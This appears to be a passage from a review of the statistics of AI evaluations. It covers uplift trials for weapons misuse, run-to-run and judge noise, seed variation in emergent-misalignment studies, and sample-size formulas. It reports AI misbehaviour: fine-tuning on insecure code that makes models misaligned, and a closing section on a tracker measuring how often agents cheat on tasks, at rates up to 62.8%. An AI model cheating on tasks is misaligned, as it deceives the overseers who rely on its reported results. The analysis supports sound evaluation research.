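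Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which Marcus compares to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the abler ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five comparisons would favor GPT-4. Marcus also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it, but a one-sided exact test gives a P value of 0.17.

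OpenAI acknowledged much of this, writing that its sample could detect only very large effects and that false negatives in this field may be far more harmful than false positives. It had kept the sample small partly because each new participant learns something about creating biological threats. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers publish both corrected and uncorrected P values, with effect sizes and intervals, and use equivalence tests to support any claim of no uplift.

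### Trials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has run uplift trials on several models. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with ten people per condition and another with eight, and neither found significant uplift. They could not find the trials' sample sizes in the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The results are usually ratios of the average score with the model to the average score without it. In trials where people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 in its own system card but a non-significant 1.5 in the card for its successors. In that later trial, Claude Opus 4 had a significant ratio of 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a non-significant 1.7. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether Opus 4 really helped people more than Sonnet 4 did.

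*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. A small trial can be enough for such a decision, since its false-positive rate is no higher than a large trial's. Its estimate of the uplift's size is less trustworthy, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance in a small sample.

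### Larger trials in 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran a trial with 57 novices. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The effect is large, but the participants were split unevenly across the tasks. Forty-seven people with programming experience did the long computing tasks, typically one each. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in the other six test sets, 206 in all, alternating between working with and without models.

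Alternation controls for differences in ability, because each person is compared with themselves. But people also differ in how much a model helps them, and for most of the questions the evidence on that comes from ten people. On one long virology task, people scored 58% without models and 53% with them, which Zhang and colleagues call statistically similar. About 15 people did that task, too few to detect a difference much smaller than 1.6 standard deviations.

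Amazon's trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), was the largest, with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In each of these four fields, 35 to 49 people had an unreleased model from the start and 85 to 92 made their first plan without it. These group sizes give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on any one measure, before correction for multiple tests.

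The rule for declaring uplift was much stricter than an ordinary significance test. On at least one measure, the gain had to be significant after Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised plans they had made without the model. Only the radiological results met the rule. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, and the new results no longer met it.

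Requiring a minimum observed gain keeps trivial differences from counting, but it lowers statistical power. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain will fall short about half the time, however many people take part. The radiological result is therefore strong evidence of uplift, while the other three results are weak evidence of its absence. In the chemical field, people did improve the operational parts of their plans when they revised them with the model.

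*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, as opposed to planning it. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks. The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

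Nine successes provide very little evidence. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that models would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the work was much harder than they expected. Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, they calculate 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate itself with 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group.

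Other outcomes lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (P = 0.059). After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that access raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because the same people attempted every step and each step depends on earlier ones. Hong and colleagues concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, although the interval for the main outcome includes a doubling.

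### How quickly the results age

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in about the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the end, so the treatment changed during the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection, and only 11% of participants used it.

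If people gained from an old model, they will probably gain at least as much from a more capable one with similar safeguards. But a finding of no uplift can become outdated when the next model is released, or when people get better at using models.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. They would save new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. Their list of public evaluations has nine entries, with different tasks and often no stated sample size. That is too few to fit a regression with more than one or two benchmarks, so for now a developer has to run another trial to find out how much a new model helps people.

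## How much does a score move when nothing about the model has changed?

Testing the same model twice on the same items usually gives two different scores. Randomness in the model's answers, the wording of the prompts, the computer that runs the test and the judge that scores the answers can all change the result. A confidence interval over items covers only part of this variation.

The width of that interval depends on how much scores differ from item to item, so it reflects anything that affects each item separately. An effect that pushes many items in the same direction shifts the whole score but hardly changes the width.

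| What varies | Does an interval over items include it? |
|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes, for items produced in the same way |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes |
| Rounding differences between computers | Mostly |
| Wording and format of the prompts | No, if every item uses the same template |
| Time and memory limits | No |
| Errors by the judge | Random errors yes, a consistent bias no |
| The training run that produced the model | No |

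### Running the same test again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score changes from run to run. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperature settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

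One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. At that score, the ordinary standard error for 500 items is 2.1 points. Comparing the squares of these figures shows that variation between runs makes up about half of the score's variance. The other half comes from the choice of tasks, which the spread across repeated runs doesn't capture. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which two models get 50 and 52 of 100 questions right and each repeats its own answers on every run. Repeated runs would show no variation, but a fresh set of questions could easily reverse the models' order.

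Newer models vary between runs too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents work on 32 web applications, reports three full runs for each of several closed models. The standard deviation of the grade, out of 100, was 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three runs.

Results on individual items are much less stable than totals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 out of 100 across five identical runs of GLM-5.1. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent completed the task in some runs and failed in others.

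The same happens with refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some of these changes came from the judge, and the total refusal rate may have moved by much less than 18 points. But a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a borderline prompt, and a user can ask again.

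### Temperature zero

A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. That order depends on the hardware and, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs that were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved it.

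Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 problems, and 1 point on another mathematics test with 500. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation, but someone who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers usually can't choose the number format.

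The effect on agents is similar. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. If those switches were independent and equally likely in either direction, the two total scores would typically differ by about one percentage point. An ordinary confidence interval includes this variation because rounding differences mostly affect each answer separately.

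Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If users will run a model at its recommended temperature, testers should use that setting too, and run the test several times.

### Wording and format

Changing only the format of a prompt can change a model's score. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites earlier work by Sclar and colleagues, who varied prompt formatting across 53 tasks. The gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst formats had a median of 6.4 points and reached 56 points on one task. A confidence interval from a test that used a single format would not account for this variation.

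In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then tested eight open models on an average of 20 versions of each problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but it got 38.2% of them right in every version and 99.2% right in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between the share of problems right in every version and the share right in at least one was 74.7 points.

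That figure compares the worst version of each problem with the best, so it doesn't mean that rewording a benchmark would move its score by 75 points. If each rewording independently made 4.4% of Phi-4's correct answers wrong, the model would solve only about 38% of the problems in all 20 rewordings, but its score on any one set of rewordings would fall by just four points. The worst-case measure is more relevant to safety, where a harmful request may need to succeed in only one wording.

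### Time and memory limits

An agent works inside a container, a closed-off software environment with limited memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It used six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

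The score moves partly because the system shuts down any container that exceeds its memory limit. Infrastructure errors interrupted 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement and 2.1% when agents had three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed between those settings, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. When agents had more than three times the recommended resources, the score rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory made the test easier by letting agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

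The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, based on ten attempts at each of 227 problems. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but did not measure this. It recommends being sceptical of differences under 3 points between models unless the testers document and match the configurations. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, memory and processor limits in version 4.0.

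Tight limits are a poor choice for dangerous-capability evaluations. An attacker can rent a bigger computer, so a failure caused by lack of memory is weak evidence about what the model could do for them.

### The judge

Most safety benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same answers, which six models had given to HarmBench's 400 requests. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. The 95% confidence intervals at these extremes would be about 10% to 17% and 33% to 42%, which don't overlap.

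The swing averaged 13.4 points over the six models but was only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. By subject, it ranged from zero for harassment to 39.6 points for copyright, and was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version of the instructions gave the most accurate results.

Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because judging the same answers again can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score when it judged them again, but its scores agreed only moderately with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

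With enough human labels, testers can correct for such errors. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The observed rate $o$ is then

$$o = sp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The observed rate is then 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. Harmful answers contribute 0.9 percentage points and false alarms contribute 1.98, so more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong. Putting 2.88% into the second formula gives 0.88/88, which recovers the true rate of 1%.

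A larger test doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 answers and 288 flags, the Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. False alarms also hide improvements. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate would fall by only 15%, to 2.44%. With this judge, the observed rate becomes too low instead of too high once more than about 17% of answers are harmful.

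### What the human labels add to the uncertainty

To apply the correction, testers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines them with the error from the test itself. In the notation used here, the standard error of the corrected rate is

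$$SE = \frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers in the test, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration sample.

Suppose people label 500 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, and the judge's error rates come out exactly as above. With 10,000 test answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.73 points. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes small adjustments for low counts, runs from 0% to 2.3%. It now contains the true rate but is about three and a half times as wide as the interval for the uncorrected rate. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about $f$, so judging another million answers would barely narrow the interval.

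When harm is this rare, testers can make better use of people's time. If people labelled 600 randomly chosen test answers and the testers ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Better still, people could read the 288 answers that the judge flagged and find about 90 real harms. Dividing by $s$ to account for harms the judge missed would give a harm rate of 1.0%, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. The testers would still need an estimate of $s$, but a rough one would do.

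Very small calibration samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to systems that recommend products or films and sometimes invent titles. For one catalogue, it estimated one of the judge's two error rates from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If $s$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.4, dividing by $s-f$ multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

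The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the test answers as on the calibration sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers need a similar assumption to reuse one calibration sample for several models. They will often have to reuse one, because a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time produces only about 100 in 10,000 answers. The error rates can also change with trivial details of the judge's instructions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the false-alarm rate of one small model, Gemma-2-9B, from 26% to 4% on one benchmark, but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. Testers therefore have to calibrate the judge with the exact instructions they use in the test.

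### Training runs

Some safety claims are about how a kind of training, such as fine-tuning, affects models in general. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and its result depends partly on the random seed, which may set the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added parameters. Ten thousand answers from one fine-tuned model describe that model precisely, but they are a sample of one for a claim about the fine-tuning method.

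Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and measured how often each model fulfilled 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning increased this rate in every combination, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, the rate after four passes through the data was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained one model with a safety measure and one without it could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of the measure.

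The number of seeds matters even more in work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. For every seed, they trained one copy on insecure code and one on secure code, collected 720 answers from each, and had a judge score them from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in the five models where the gap was significant for at least one seed.

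| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently. That count depends heavily on the significance threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap than Qwen3-235B with both seeds but doesn't count as consistent, and all five models had a gap in the same direction with both seeds. The results are good evidence that the effect's size varies between models and seeds, but weaker evidence that the other ten models don't reliably show it.

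Two seeds are also too few to measure the variation between training runs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap is 1.5 points, and a 95% interval that treats the two training runs as the sample extends 6.8 points to either side. With the same spread between runs, three seeds would reduce the 6.8 points to 1.9, and five seeds would reduce it to 0.9. The interval shrinks so quickly because two results give almost no information about how much further results would vary. An analyst could estimate the variation better by pooling it across models, but only by assuming it is similar in all of them.

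The measured rate also depends on which questions are asked. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original experiment found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected after seeing results, but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate depends on the judge and on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which used three seeds, tested a range of these thresholds. The rates changed, but the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning came out the same way.

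Changing the seed doesn't change the content of the training data either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the examples. A few aligned examples at first appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the result changed once the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning. To support a claim about insecure code in general, researchers would need to train on several independently written datasets, with several seeds for each.

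## How many items does it take to tell two models apart?

Telling two models apart usually takes more items than scoring one, because the difference between two scores contains the error in both. Miller sets out a method for planning and analysing comparisons of language models. It needs fewer items, in large part because both models answer the same ones.

### Pairing

Take again the developer whose update cut the refusal rate from 90% to 80%. With 50 requests for the old version and 50 different ones for the new, the power to detect the fall was 29%. If both versions get the same 50 requests, the developer can subtract one score from the other on each request and analyse the 50 differences. The standard error is then

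$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $r$ is the correlation between them across items. Models tend to find the same items hard, so $r$ is usually positive, and subtracting removes the difficulty they share. With $r$ at 0.5, the standard error falls from 7.1 points to 5.1 and the power rises to 50%. For 80% power the developer needs about 102 requests, instead of 196 for each version.

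Readers can't do this calculation from two published scores and their standard errors alone, so Miller asks developers to also publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on 5,000 mathematics problems but about 3 points lower on two smaller tests. Dreadnought therefore wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant in the paired analysis.

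### Miller's sample-size formula

The number of independent items needed for a paired comparison is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Smallest true difference the test should detect | 0.03 |
| $z_{\alpha/2}$ | Cut-off for a two-sided test with false-positive rate $\alpha$ | 1.96, for 5% |
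| $z_\beta$ | Allowance for a false-negative rate of $\beta$ | 0.84, for 80% power |
| $\omega^2$ | Variance, from item to item, of the true gap between the models | 1/9 |
| $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ | Variance of one answer's score around the model's true average on that item, averaged over items | 1/6 each |
| $K_A$, $K_B$ | Answers per item from each model | 1 or 10 |

If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the average scores the models would reach on an item over endless trials, then

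$$\omega^2 = \text{Var}(x_A)+\text{Var}(x_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)$$

The example values describe a test whose items range evenly from impossible to trivial. Each model's true success rate has a variance of 1/12 across items, and the variance from randomness in its answers averages 1/6. Miller mistakenly attributes the 1/9 to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates. That correlation would give 1/12, and 1/9 requires a correlation of 1/3.

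With one answer per item from each model, the terms in the bracket add up to 4/9 and the formula gives about 3,870 items. With ten answers each, it gives about 1,260. Collecting more answers per item can't reduce the required number of items below about 970.

That floor exists because $\omega^2$ is not divided by $K$. One model may be better at some items and worse at others, so a new set of items would give a different average gap, no matter how precisely the tester measured each item. The floor disappears if the claim covers only the items in the test, or if one model leads by the same amount on every item.

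Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a version of the example with no randomness in the answers. A test that takes one random answer per question needs nearly four times as many questions.

Whether to add items or collect more answers per item depends on what each costs. Collecting one answer per item from each model takes about 7,700 answers for 3,870 items, while collecting ten takes about 25,000 for 1,260 items. If a new item costs as much as an answer, the cheapest design collects one answer per item from each model. If an item costs 100 times as much, which is plausible for an expert-written task, the cheapest design collects about 12.

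Repeated answers are especially useful for comparing two versions of the same model, which usually succeed and fail on similar items. If their true success rates had a correlation of 0.9 across items, the example would need about 3,050 items with one answer per item but only 440 with ten. It would need at least 145 items no matter how many answers were collected for each.

A tester who can't add items can solve the formula for $\delta$ instead. The table does this with the same variances as the example.

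| Items | Detectable gap, one answer each | Ten answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 points | 17 | 15 |
| 100 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| 400 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Cybench, a set of hacking problems, has 40 tasks. Under these assumptions, a gap of less than 15 points would be hard to detect on a test of that size, no matter how many times each task was repeated.

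Removing the randomness in answers takes less computation on multiple-choice tests. If the model answers in a single token, the tester can record the probability it gives to the correct option instead of sampling an answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false item right if it would otherwise have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if the rate was 40%. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% before, their variance across items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as with one random answer per item, but sampling more answers per item can no longer reduce it.

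### Items that come in families

The formula assumes that items are independent, but test items often come in families, such as ten questions about one passage or ten phrasings of one request. The effective sample size is then the number of items divided by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. In Kaur's example, families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in such families, their effective sample size would be about 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it would be about 153.

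Real families differ in size, and nobody knows $\rho$ beforehand. Miller gives a formula that uses the scores themselves:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}}{n}$$

$T_c$ is the sum, over all items in family $c$, of each item's score minus the average score for the whole test. If scores in the same family tend to be high or low together, these differences cancel less, and the standard error grows.

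The correction can be large. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.1, even though it also asks several questions about each passage.

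Testers comparing two models should apply the formula to the difference between the models' scores on each item. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out. Clustering still matters when a passage is easier for one model than the other.

### Where the normal formulas fail

Miller's intervals use the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this works with few observations. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items with known success rates. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

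In small tests, the normal interval and the bootstrap both fell well short of the target. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to the target at every test size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often described as exact, was wider than necessary.

Part of the failure comes from the standard error formula. When a model gets every item right or every item wrong, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the normal interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates uniformly from 0 to 100%, which makes every possible score equally likely. In a ten-item test, two of the 11 possible scores (0 and 10) produce zero-width intervals, so coverage can't exceed 82%. In a three-item test, two of the four do, so it can't exceed 50%.

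In a real test of 20 questions about using software tools, some models' normal intervals also extended outside the range of 0% to 100%, and others had zero width. For a model with a true success rate of 95%, the normal interval from 20 questions contains that rate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson's. If the model gets all 20 right, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, and Wilson's from 84% to 100%.

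The Bayesian interval for a single score is based on the initial assumption that every success rate is equally plausible. After $S$ successes in $N$ items, the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$. The middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval. For 20 successes in 20 items, it runs from 84% to 99.9%.

The same approach can give the probability that one model is better than another. For the developer who saw 45 refusals out of 50 before an update and 40 out of 50 after it, the P value was 0.16. The Bayesian calculation gives a 91% probability that the old version refuses more often. This probability is more useful for deciding whether to release the update, although it depends on the starting assumption that all refusal rates are equally plausible.

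The normal formula is also unreliable for paired comparisons in small samples. If both versions received the same 50 requests, the update might turn six refusals into answers and one answer into a refusal. The formula puts this result almost exactly at the 5% significance level. But only seven outcomes changed, and if each change were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time.

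Clustered tests are harder still. Bowyer and colleagues simulated families of five questions and found that even Miller's clustered standard error gave too little coverage when there were few families. It estimates the variation between families from the data, and two or six families give a poor estimate. Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats each family as having its own success rate:

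$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall success rate and $\theta_t$ is its rate on family $t$. The larger $d$ is, the closer the family rates are to $\theta$. The correlation within a family is $1/(1+d)$, so $d=9$ corresponds to the $\rho$ of 0.1 in the earlier example. To fit the model, a computer draws thousands of candidate pairs of $\theta$ and $d$, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and computes the interval from the weighted values of $\theta$. Among the methods tested, only this one had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

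These simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the true rates came from the same distributions that the methods assumed, which guarantees that the intervals have the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched assumptions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal formulas.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller mainly about small tests. Both recommend error bars on every score and adjustments for pairing and clustering, and Bowyer and colleagues accept formulas based on the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. Miller recommends those formulas as the general method and applies them to a coding test with 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues would use other methods below a few hundred items, and point out that these take almost no extra effort and work equally well on large tests. Their case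 is stronger for analysing results, but Miller's formula is still better for planning a test, since it usually calls for enough items to make the normal approximation reasonable.

When harms are rare, though, even a few hundred items are too few for the normal interval. With 300 prompts and a true harm rate of 1%, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval. The normal approximation needs a reasonable number of harmful answers as well as items, and here only three harmful answers are expected.

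### Halving a harm rate of 1%

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last. Kaur calculated the power of public safety suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 14.9% for a suite the size of XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench's Chinese subset (2,100). On a suite the size of AdvBench, the older model would produce about five harmful answers and the newer one two or three. Chance could easily create or hide a difference that small.

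Kaur's percentages match a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test could also detect a decline, but with 2,100 prompts its power would be about 47%. To reach 80% power, a developer would need about 3,680 prompts per model in a one-sided test or 4,670 in a two-sided one. If the prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the two-sided test would need almost 8,900 per model.

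These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. If the new model failed only on prompts that the old one also failed on, pairing the results by prompt would greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, to about 1,600 for 80% power in a two-sided test. If the two models failed on unrelated prompts, pairing would barely reduce it.

Differences in common harms are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 8% to 4% takes about 550 prompts per model in a two-sided test, and Kaur found that half of the eight suites had adequate power for this. A suite too small to compare two models may still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate.

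### What 25 scenarios can show about cheating

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 from 1.2% to 7.8%.

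It is uncertain whether Fable 5.2 cheats five times as often as Astra. The interval for Opus 5.5 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly what would result if the model cheated in a fifth of its runs in each of five scenarios and never in the other 20. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of its runs in a single scenario, which would give a standard error of 0.8 points.

If Fable 5.2's results vary as much as Opus 5.5's, an unpaired comparison with Astra gives a gap of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.0. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a paired analysis is possible and might give a clearer result. If Astra's one bad scenario were also among Fable's five, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 6.3 points. But the whole gap would then come from four scenarios, too few for the normal formula to be reliable. If each of the four were equally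 likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

The gap is therefore moderate evidence that Astra cheats less than Fable 5.2 on tasks of this kind, but very weak evidence about how much less. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios come from only 11 environments, so the evidence would be weaker still if scenarios from the same environment produced similar results. Picking out the lowest score among 20 models also tends to exaggerate that model's lead, which a later section covers.

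Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but firmer conclusions about other tasks would also require more scenarios. If the true gap is 3.3 points and scenarios vary as they do in this example, 80% power would require about 60 independent scenarios if pairing doesn't help, or about 40 with the overlap described above.

Larger gaps are much clearer. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The standard error would be largest if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, and even then it would be about 10 points. The difference from Astra is therefore beyond doubt. It is less certain that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%.

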